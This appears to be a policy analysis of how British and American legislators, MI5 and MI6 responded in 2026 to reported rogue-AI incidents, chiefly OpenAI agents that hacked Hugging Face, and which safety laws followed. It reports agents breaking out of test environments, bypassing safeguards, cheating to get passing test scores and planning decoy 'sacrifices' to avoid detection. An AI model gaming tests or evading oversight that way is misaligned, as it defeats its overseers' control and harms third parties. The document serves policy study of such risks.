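OpenAI, represented by Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told MPs "I cannot assure the committee" when speaking about rogue AI, and added that more incidents might come to light (Constantin, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the company would disclose more cases of its models acting without permission, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose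 more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026).

Still, such an admission is better evidence for a legislator than the forecasts by AI executives that peers had quoted in January, because a company has no obvious commercial reason to tell Parliament that it can't promise its product's break-ins will end.

In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Byrne, senior officials admitted on 13 October that the government had still not decided how or when to act. He also complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over which rules they wanted.

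The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI. In its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee cited whistleblowers' evidence, resignations by safety experts and extreme warnings from "the highest levels of national and international security". The security warnings were therefore one of three reasons for the inquiry, and MPs had planned its first session before the latest warning.

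### Who is "rogue" in the committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November 2026. In it, MPs wrote that agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards, and that this had damaged public trust in AI. A few paragraphs later, they cited McCallum on "rogue actors" interested in using AI for reconnaissance, attacks and biological weapons. His speech had also raised the prospect of AI that could out-think people, but the MPs did not cite him on that in their opening account of the danger.

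MPs relied on MI5 for their account of the threat from people, and on the incidents for their account of the threat from autonomous agents. This difference in sources is some of the clearest support so far for the claim about security agencies. However, the threat from people did not displace the threat from autonomous agents. The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting, of powers to stop a deployment and of enforceable controls on how companies train and use models internally.

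The gap in internal controls matters most for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says the model driving the intrusion was internal and was never put on the market, so a law that only required tests before release might have missed it. Regulating AI "at the point of use", as the government prefers, might have missed it too, since nobody outside OpenAI was using the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that even the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents with their most powerful models, may not cover this one.

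The MPs also worried that Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, are "difficult to control once released". Control here means a developer's or government's power over who uses a model and how. The MPs were concerned that developers can no longer recall these models after release, not that an agent might evade its operator.

### Letters from Congress

American legislators also began with the companies. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. He was dissatisfied with their replies, as he explained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI told him it was working towards automatic shutdown procedures, but it withheld the logs of the July break-in. The Next Web reported that, in the meantime,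 OpenAI staff would pause a suspicious activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

More letters followed in the second week of September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation and demanded internal communications from OpenAI by 1 October. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley accused OpenAI of giving the outside investigators too little and quoted two Anthropic researchers. Jacob Coxon had just resigned, saying that the companies were gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

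Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, relied on outside audits, researchers and reporting by *The New York Times*. In *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), he described agents that had worried about being caught and planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. He argued for mandatory independent audits like those he and Hawley had proposed in a 2025 bill. His office called the Hugging Face breach a loss-of-control scenario, a term Narayan had avoided two days earlier.

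Among the legislators, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, gave security agencies the largest role. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to give federal cyber-security agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess its models. He did not quote the agencies to show that OpenAI was dangerous. That week, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar was its House sponsor.

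### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) names five witnesses, none of whom came from a security agency: Chris Painter, the president of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cyber-security company.

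Painter told senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat on their tests. He put the number of agents launched at about 10,000, whereas the figure in METR's report is tens of thousands. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots". When asked how soon AI would reason in a form that people could no longer clearly read, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen it in an OpenAI model the year before.

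The main subject was who should be liable. Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm explained that this is hard to apply because criminal law usually requires proof of intent, and when an agent commits the break-in, there may be no person who intended it. He suggested holding companies strictly liable, meaning responsible regardless of intent, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes other options under debate, including the federal law against computer hacking and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers.

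Gaudette described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system directed a human attacker towards the network that ran the plant and tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The hearing's title was broad enough to cover both AI-assisted attacks like this one and incidents involving rogue AI.

Legislators also raised China, although none suggested that it had anything to do with Hugging Face. Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slowing down would put America at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, found it odd to suppose that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

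Legislators can therefore bring a hostile state into a debate about misaligned AI without blaming it for the harm. Peters and Ernst cited China as a reason for caution about the remedy, as Ben Spencer and Lord Markham had cited hostile states in Westminster. Gallego's answer gives some reason to doubt that China would welcome uncontrolled agents. It gives less reason to think China would slow its research, because a government can keep agents off its public internet and still build powerful ones in its laboratories.

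### Lapse, escape or failure

The table compares how politicians described the events and whom they expected to answer for them.

| Speaker | Words used | Who must answer | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | "Security lapses" | OpenAI and Anthropic | Fuller disclosure |
| Onwurah | Agents "escaped" and "hacked" | The government, for its rules | Answers on reporting and legal duties |
| Narayan | "Incidents" | Nobody by name | Stronger containment and cyber-defence |
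| Hawley | AI "going rogue"; "reckless" leaders | OpenAI | Company liability |
| Blumenthal | "Rogue operations"; "stunning failure" | OpenAI | Compulsory independent audits |
| Business committee | Agents have "broken out" | The government, for gaps in the law | Ten changes to the safety framework |

None of the legislators in the table blamed a foreign state. The Americans mostly blamed the company, while the British MPs asked what their own government was doing, which is natural when the company is American. Narayan came closest to blaming the software. He wrote that how each agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone", and he named the companies only as the sources of the reports.

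When Hawley asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", he plainly thought the answer was OpenAI. He wasn't using "rogue" to excuse the company, though the word might seem to do so because a rogue employee acts without the employer's approval. But "rogue" also suggests a sudden rebellion, whereas METR described agents that cheated to get a passing score, a more ordinary fault that developers can look for in training.

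The technical term "misalignment" was more common among the people closest to the problem. METR wrote of "misalignment incidents", and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases under a new framework for reporting "misalignment", according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Neither Onwurah's letter nor Narayan's statement contains the word.

### Whether incidents move legislators more than officials do

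The order of events suggests that the incidents themselves prompted legislators to respond. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, and Casar's letter followed 20 days later, before METR had reported or Coxon had resigned. By the time McCallum spoke in October, Congress had held a hearing, two Commons committees had taken up the subject and the government had made its statement, so his speech cannot have prompted any of these.

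Comparison with the spring supports the same conclusion. In March, no senator took up Gabbard's sentence about autonomous machines. Six months later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on machines that had acted against a company on their own. The comparison is imperfect, because a chairman chooses the subject of his hearing and the March session took place during a war. But Gabbard's sentence gave senators nothing to investigate, while the Hugging Face incident involved a victim, a company and logs they could demand.

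The September letters are harder to attribute to the break-in alone. Hawley's letter of 9 September came 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but only 14 days after METR's report and within days of Coxon's resignation. Congress is usually away for most of August, which accounts for some of the delay. The rest of the delay suggests that senators needed other people to explain the incident. Without METR's report, they would have known that OpenAI's agents had hacked a company, but probably not that hundreds of them had organised the attack together. In indexing terms, the senators were following sources, but these were auditors, journalists and AI researchers.

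For some of the most active legislators, the incidents also strengthened a case they were already making. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill dated from 2025, and Sanders had held his panel on the existential threat of AI in April. The dozens of members who signed Casar's letter would be better evidence of a change, but a researcher would first need to check how many had never raised the subject before.

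British interest also predated the summer. According to Parallel Parliament, Iqbal Mohamed had asked ministers in February to add loss of control to the National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious risks. In a Commons question in May, an MP cited scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates on existential risk, according to Westminster Brief. The incidents moved the subject from individual MPs and peers to select committees, which could summon the companies.

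Security agencies played a mostly practical role throughout. The National Cyber Security Centre (2026) wrote to the Commons Treasury Committee about frontier AI models on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure, and in August it published the advice on AI agents that Narayan cited. In the United States, former officials and other experts warned that ageing systems, contractors and the government's own use of AI could open federal networks to similar accidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). They treated misbehaving agents as a national security problem even when no enemy was involved.

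The incidents explain the timing of the autumn's scrutiny much better than any agency statement does, but they explain the proposed remedies less well. After the same break-in, Narayan focused on cyber-security, Hawley on liability, Blumenthal on audits and Sanders on a ban. At least the last three already wanted something close to what they proposed.

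## What MI5 and MI6 said in late 2026

Ken McCallum gave his next annual speech on 13 October 2026, the day OpenAI told MPs that it could not rule out more rogue AI. He called Russia "aggressor number one", according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), and said MI5 was putting more resources into state threats than it had during the Cold War. He also spoke about AI again, giving new evidence about terrorists and a blunter warning about the technology itself.

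### Terrorists, bioweapons and "an actor"

McCallum said that AI was "supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders, and that it could tailor propaganda to each person. MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Constantin reports that McCallum worried most about a misuse that had not happened yet, AI's potential to "change the stakes" on bioweapons, including new ones. He also called AI a risk in itself, because humans have no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are".

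The statement about terrorists is the most concrete of these, but it establishes only that they tried to use AI. Anything AI told them may have been available elsewhere. If any of them stand trial, prosecutors may have to produce some of the evidence in open court, where legislators could judge it for themselves.

Legislators can already compare the bioweapons warning with independent expert opinion. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that the more immediate concern was states and well-resourced groups, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". She thinks know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers. According to Al-Monitor's summary, McCallum was most concerned about terrorists. The difference affects policy because a test of whether a chatbot can guide a beginner would not measure how much it helps a trained biologist.

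The table compares the AI passages in his two speeches.

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | "Already" trying to use AI | MI5 has caught some trying |
| Worst misuse | None singled out | Bioweapons |
| AI with no hostile person behind it | Autonomous systems that "may evade" human control | An actor that can out-think people |
| MI5's response | Look ahead to the risk, as GCHQ and AISI should | A new assessment centre |

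In 2025, McCallum said far more about autonomous systems than about hostile uses of AI. Press accounts of the 2026 speech deal mostly with misuse, which suggests that the emphasis had shifted, although journalists chose what to report. The list of misuses had not grown much. The main changes were the claim to have caught people and the choice of a worst case.

McCallum's warning about AI itself also went further, now covering AI that can out-think people. In January 2026, Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster had applied his 2025 warning to superintelligence, which he had not discussed. Such an AI is close to what they meant, so a peer could now quote him on that subject without stretching his words. But the new warning is about intelligence, and a very capable system might still do what its operators want. The 2025 warning describes loss of control more directly because it is about systems that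 evade oversight.

Security officials also use the word "actor" for spies, hackers and terrorists. Applying it to AI brings the technology within MI5's usual work but could mislead a legislator about misalignment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how a test scored them. A legislator who thought of them as an enemy with a plan would pay less attention to the test and to how the agents were trained.

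Commentators mostly focused on the part about people, as Ronald and Paton Walsh did in their opening sentence. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), described the danger as the power of AI "in the hands of bad actors". She complained that McCallum had said too little about social media algorithms that radicalise teenagers. Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, picked out the terrorists, drones and bioweapons, and compared the speech to a spy film script. A year earlier, the headlines had focused on the warning about autonomous AI, so audiences do not always pick up on the same threat when an agency head describes both.

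### A single assessment for the whole government

McCallum used the speech to announce the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), whose task, he said, is to "separate the bluster from the realities". It sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that it will produce "all-source assessments", which combine secret intelligence with police information, technical research and published material.

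The centre is MI5's third of this kind, after those for terrorism and state threats. The terrorism centre sets the national threat level, which is public. A similar scale for AI would give legislators something to quote besides speeches, though a single level could hardly describe the risks from both bioweapons and runaway agents.

Asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth". Without it, departments might offer competing views, and ministers had already given Parliament different accounts of autonomous AI. Lord Hanson of the Home Office had written of misalignment, while Kanishka Narayan at the science department had blamed weak controls. An agreed assessment would make it harder for a minister to pick whichever account suited the department's policy, at least inside government.

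The arrangement could also bring misalignment into MI5's regular work. AISI's researchers study how models behave when nobody is attacking them, and their findings would now reach the Home Secretary through a service she already relies on for advice about terrorism. Officials who regard loss of control as science fiction might take it more seriously if MI5 warned them about it.

A single assessment is easier to defend on a question of fact than on a forecast. A terrorist cell either has or hasn't bought a particular chemical, and having a dozen departments guess separately would not help. Whether AI systems will escape human control in the next few years is a forecast, and well-informed people disagree about it. If AITAC settles on one answer, that disagreement will remain but be harder for outsiders to see.

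Of the four members, only AISI has teams devoted to alignment and control. MI5 and the National Crime Agency investigate people, and the NCSC spends much of its time on hackers, although it also advises on how to contain AI agents. AISI's staff might persuade the others, or they might find that a draft on misuse progresses quickly because three of the bodies have case files to contribute, while the section on misalignment rests on laboratory tests that only AISI's staff fully understand. According to Khanna's summary, the intelligence agencies were working with AISI to keep an edge over people who want to misuse AI, which is a worthwhile aim but covers only half of AISI's work.

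AISI could also become less independent as a source. Peers have quoted its published research because they could read it. If its researchers help to write a secret assessment and then publish a paper that contradicts it, ministers will be embarrassed. The announcement doesn't stop AISI from publishing, but officials may come to prefer that its papers contain no surprises.

### The caveats that went missing in 2002

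Quoting secret assessments in public has gone badly for Britain before. In September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body that agrees assessments for ministers. The forces that invaded Iraq the following year found no stockpiles. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an inquiry into the intelligence and reported in July 2004.

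The Butler Review found no evidence of deliberate distortion. It concluded that the dossier's judgments went to the outer limits of the available intelligence, but not beyond them. However, the committee's secret assessments had warned ministers how thin some of the evidence was, and the review faulted the dossier for not making those warnings clear enough. Readers could therefore think that the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. Butler found that Blair may have reinforced this impression when he told the Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

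The best-known example is the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Intelligence officers believed this referred to battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not say so, and some newspapers took it to mean long-range missiles. Butler thought the dossier should not have included the claim without explaining what officers believed it referred to. He also concluded that publishing the dossier with the Joint Intelligence Committee's authority had led people to rely on the intelligence more than it justified.

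A warning about AI can lose its caveats when a secret assessment is turned into a public speech, as in 2002, or when a parliamentarian repeats the speech, as when Earl Russell dropped McCallum's "may". Anyone with the text of the speech can correct the second kind of error, but correcting the first requires access to the assessment, which almost nobody has.

News reports can also make a warning less specific. BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* summarised the 2025 passage as a warning that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. The summary is accurate, but a reader could not tell from it whether McCallum meant terrorists using chatbots or software that nobody controls.

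In 2026, McCallum also vouched for his own judgment, saying that in 30 years he had received reports of "untold thousands" of threats and that he was "not easy to alarm". This is probably true, and it is a reason to listen to him. But he was also asking for trust, and his experience is mostly of assessing people, while nobody has 30 years of experience assessing AI that might out-think its makers.

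The comparison with Iraq has limits. In 2002, the decisive facts were in another country, hidden by a hostile government, and legislators were deciding whether to go to war. Much of the evidence on misalignment is public, and most of the proposed remedies, such as testing models before release, would do limited damage if the warning proved wrong. A secret claim that terrorists are close to having an AI-designed pathogen would be more like the Iraqi case, because few people could check it and the government might want drastic powers in response.

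Butler recommended that governments separate assessment from advocacy more clearly when they use intelligence in public debate. He also asked the intelligence community to review how it expressed uncertainty and minority views. British analysts now use a fixed scale of probability words, on which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. AITAC could use that scale to publish its main judgments, and note where its partner bodies disagreed and which claims rest on open research. The result would be somewhat less neat than a single version, but an MP could then quote a judgment together with the doubts about it.

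### What the Intelligence and Security Committee can check

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, it can examine the spending, administration and policy of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and some of their operations, usually after they have ended. AITAC is part of MI5, so the committee can ask to see its assessments. It is the only group of legislators that could compare them with McCallum's public statements and tell Parliament whether he had left out any important doubts.

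A Secretary of State can withhold sensitive information from the committee, and the prime minister can require it to remove passages from a report before publication. Members cannot show colleagues what they have read, so an MP who doubts MI5 has to trust the committee's nine members instead, who are more independent because they do not work for MI5.

The committee can also be slow, though not always through its own fault. It sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the report wasn't published until July 2020, after a general election and a long wait for the government to set up a new committee. A similar delay to a report on AI would be a serious problem, because the debate can change a lot in nine months. Nine months before McCallum's October speech, peers were still debating loss of control mainly as a prediction.

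AISI is also difficult for Parliament to scrutinise because it belongs to the science department, not to one of the three agencies. The Intelligence and Security Committee can look at intelligence work elsewhere in government only as far as a memorandum with the prime minister allows. The Commons science committee can question AISI but has no right to see MI5's secrets. Unless the two committees cooperate, both may be unable to see how AITAC drew its conclusions from AISI's research.

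### MI6 asks for hotlines with China

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, on 5 December. She called the peril from AI "real" and urged countries to get ready for "broad, complex cyber disruption". ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that MI6 was tracking the danger that rogue actors would use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack infrastructure and the cryptography on which the world economy depends.

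Metreweli also raised loss of control. She described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, as "imminent". She said governments needed mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities from growing beyond "our ability to oversee or control them". Fourteen months earlier, McCallum had called autonomous systems a potential future risk.

MI6's chief, Metreweli, talked about machines even though the agency's legal remit covers only people abroad. That remit may affect how much MI6 knows about them. Metreweli said that MI6 was "with the labs" and took part in debates about safety. If her view of AI self-improvement comes partly from AI companies, MI6 and Anthropic may not be independent sources for a legislator who quotes both.

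Her requests went well beyond defence against hostile states. She urged developers to open their laboratories and technology to testing, and to keep people involved in all key decisions. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she wanted independent tests before release and addressed the request to companies "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai". She said that no country could make AI safe alone, and that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement. *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (Europeans TODAY, 2026) notes that she announced no agreement with Beijing.

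A crisis hotline suits a danger that falls between the two usual frames. Suppose a British company's AI agent entered a Chinese power network without being told to. Officials in Beijing might take this for an attack and retaliate. A phone call could prevent a war over a software fault, provided that Chinese officials believed it. American legislators had often cited China as a reason to speed up AI development or resist restraints on it, but Metreweli, the head of MI6, treated China as a government that Britain needed to be able to reach.

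In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) discussed misunderstanding before making her proposals. She described hostile acts short of war, for which there are no settled rules, and the growing risk of miscalculation. If autonomous tools spread in those conditions, she said, "we may face unprecedented danger". The headline of Lin's article reports her warning of "unprecedented danger" but omits the "may" and the hostile acts short of war, so a legislator who took the phrase from the headline would miss both.

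Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) emphasised a different remedy, presenting Metreweli as the latest figure to call for stronger cyber-security. A minister could cite that report to support spending on network defences, while a backbencher could cite Lin's to support compulsory testing. Metreweli did not clearly support compulsion. She said that regulation would lag behind the technology, and that people should develop "an adaptive moral framework" without waiting for anyone to compel them. Companies that prefer voluntary commitments could quote those remarks to support their position.

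### Who had quoted the speeches by early December

At least one group of legislators, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had cited McCallum's speech by then. Its November report cited him on hostile actors, but its opening account of the danger did not cite him on AI itself.

McCallum's 2025 speech gives some idea of how long a quotation takes to spread. His 2026 speech was 53 days old on 5 December. At the same point after the 2025 speech, only one of the main parliamentary exchanges on advanced AI, a written question, had named him as a source. The Lords debate built around his words came after 12 weeks and Earl Russell's question after 14. If the 2026 speech followed the same timetable, the most informative uses of "smarter than we are" would come in January 2027.

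Metreweli spoke on a Saturday, so legislators could not quote her at an ordinary sitting of Parliament until Monday 7 December. It is too soon to say whether they will pick out the rogue actors, the hotlines or the warning about control.

It will also be hard to separate her influence from that of Andy Burnham, the prime minister, who warned in the same week that AI was in danger of developing beyond human control. An MP who wants to cite an authority for that fear may well choose Burnham over the chief of MI6, because he has to answer questions in the Commons and the MP can ask him what he intends to do about it.

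## Which safety measures passed, and what they guard against

By early December 2026, the heads of MI5 and MI6 had both warned that people might lose control of AI, but Britain still had no law on how companies build or contain their most powerful models. California and the European Union had such laws, although neither has a security agency like MI5.

The table covers the main measures since 2024, including two British bills that had not become law. The fifth column shows whether a measure would reduce the harm from a misaligned system when no hostile actor is involved.

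| Measure | Date | Binding on companies? | Threat named | Helps without a hostile actor? | Role of security officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British frontier AI bill | Promised in 2024 | Never published | Not specified | Depends on the text | None known |
| Renaming of AISI | February 2025 | No | Weapons, cyber-attacks, crime; later, the models themselves | Yes, through research | NCSC named as a partner |
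| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Voluntary, but tied to binding law | Loss of control and three others | Yes | Independent experts led the drafting |
| Alignment Project (UK) | July 2025 | No, it funds research | Misalignment | Yes, if the research succeeds | None known |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Catastrophic harm, including from models that evade control | Yes | None known; academics supplied the main report |
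| US defence act for 2026 | December 2025 | Partly | Mainly China, theft and tampering | A little | Unclear, though agency heads brief the committees every year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Yes, from 2027 | Much as in California | Yes | None known |
| US order on frontier models | June 2026 | No | "External threats" and theft by adversaries | Only if testers look for misalignment | Unclear |
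| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | September 2026 | Would be, if passed | Superintelligence | Yes, in Britain | None known |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | AI that does not work as intended | Yes, if the audits are thorough | Intelligence director chairs the task force |
| US chip licensing rule | November 2026 | Yes | Chinese access to computing power | Barely | Unclear |

Ken McCallum's October 2025 speech cannot have prompted the renaming, the European code, the Alignment Project or SB 53, because all four came before it. New York's legislature had also passed its bill by then. The British measures that followed the speech were mostly funding and research, such as the money for incident response that Kanishka Narayan announced in September 2026.

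### AISI's new name and its alignment work

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists dangers that all involve people misusing AI: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, and Kyle promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

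Kyle also said that AISI's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's 2023 mandate. The press release partly supports both views, since it promises continuity but says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

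Kyle gave Parliament a fuller account ten days later. In a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he repeated the list of misuses and named the NCSC as a partner. He then cited a scientific report, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* led by Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Dame Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, and explained the new name in terms of weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

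The word "security" in AISI's new name didn't push out research on misalignment in the first year. The House of Lords Library briefing describes the institute's control and alignment teams, citing a post AISI published on 11 March 2025, 25 days after Kyle's announcement. The Alignment Project followed in July, and its fund had grown by 80% by the following February. Some of the extra money came from OpenAI, though, and nobody can say what AISI would have spent under its old name.

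There was less protection against bias and discrimination. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with them elsewhere, both through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. The government may have thought AISI could study dangerous models more effectively without those subjects, but people worried about biased AI lost the attention of the government's best-known testing body.

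The AI Now Institute objected on different grounds, arguing that frontier models have their own cyber vulnerabilities, so using them in defence and national security could make the country less safe. That danger involves both threats, because a hostile state could exploit the weaknesses and a faulty model could give a British commander bad advice without any enemy interference.

The government had also accepted a recommendation in January 2025 to keep expanding AISI, and said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. That could have given AISI a legal footing that didn't depend on any one minister's support, and perhaps powers over companies. By November 2026, the Commons business committee was still listing gaps in the law, including the lack of any power to stop a deployment. A statutory regulator with power over releases could have placed a heavy burden on AI companies, which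 the institute's new name did not.

### The missing bill and the superintelligence ban

The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. In March 2025, Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course". The House of Lords Library cites a Guardian report from that June that ministers had dropped plans for a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. By December, Liz Kendall, the new technology secretary, no longer wanted an "all-encompassing bill" and preferred to act in specific areas.

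Each change of plan had a plausible reason. A short bill would have missed many of the harms people care about, and a long one would have been hard to write. But the changes left Britain with neither bill. MI5 did not cause the delay, which began before McCallum's speech, and the government was still undecided a year after his warning.

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).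 The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

The letter's signatories described superintelligence as a "national and international security threat", the label ControlAI had been promoting. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers, as well as Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster, who had spoken in the January debate. Robin Butler, the former head of the civil service who led the 2004 review of intelligence on Iraq's weapons, also signed. The signatories' experience of government made the letter hard to dismiss, but the security label did not persuade ministers.

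The number of supporters also gives some idea of how much support the label could win for a proposal. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement calling superintelligence a security threat. Just over 70, or about one in 20 members of the two Houses, signed the September letter. The two lists are not strictly comparable, because the letter may have circulated for only a few days. But it is easier to agree that something threatens national security than to support banning it, and ministers had already done the first without the second in the January debate.

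The ban would guard against both misaligned and stolen superintelligence by stopping developers from building it. But it would apply only in Britain until other countries joined, and officials would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it. It would also do little about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents fell far short of superintelligence. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule rarely become law without government support, which Sobel did not have when the Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November.

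### Binding rules against China

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and members attach many other subjects to it because they regard it as essential. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which President Trump signed in December 2025, bars the Pentagon from using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also restricts American investment in Chinese AI and requires a framework for protecting the Pentagon's AI from theft and tampering. These provisions reflect a view of China as mainly a competitor and of AI as an asset to protect, which the intelligence chiefs also presented in their hearings three months later.

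A different kind of provision in the act told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced AI, including AGI. The committee was to study how the department should adopt, govern and oversee such AI, and what adversaries were doing. A committee that takes oversight seriously would have to consider whether these systems would obey their operators. But the committee can only advise the Pentagon and has no authority over the companies that build the models.

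The 2027 bill was taking a similar direction. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) describes Taiwan, AI and supply chains as the leading subjects in the House and Senate proposals, which aim to counter Beijing in several areas. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

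The chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The Commerce Department now requires licences for such chips when a data centre supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule might slow Chinese developers, and it might give American ones time to be careful, as Mark Beall had argued to the China committee in 2025. It does not address the risk of a misaligned American model running legally on American chips.

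### Voluntary vetting and the White House accord

The June 2026 executive order came closer to addressing domestic models. Newsday (2026) reports that it lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if the developer agrees. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's stated aims, which are to harden computer systems against "external threats", protect American technology from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" and develop the country's own AI capabilities. The phrase "external threats" would not ordinarily include a model that turns against its own operator.

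In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) nevertheless sees the order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a more cautious approach from an administration that had earlier given companies a fair amount of freedom. But he also notes that faster adoption of advanced AI is a stated aim of both directives. The more cautious approach therefore meant checking models while still expanding their use.

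It is difficult to establish what the government checks for. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), ARI argued that members of Congress needed the framework while they were trying to write guardrails into law. Like MPs who hear an MI5 speech without seeing the assessment behind it, members of Congress lacked the underlying document, in this case a plan for testing commercial products.

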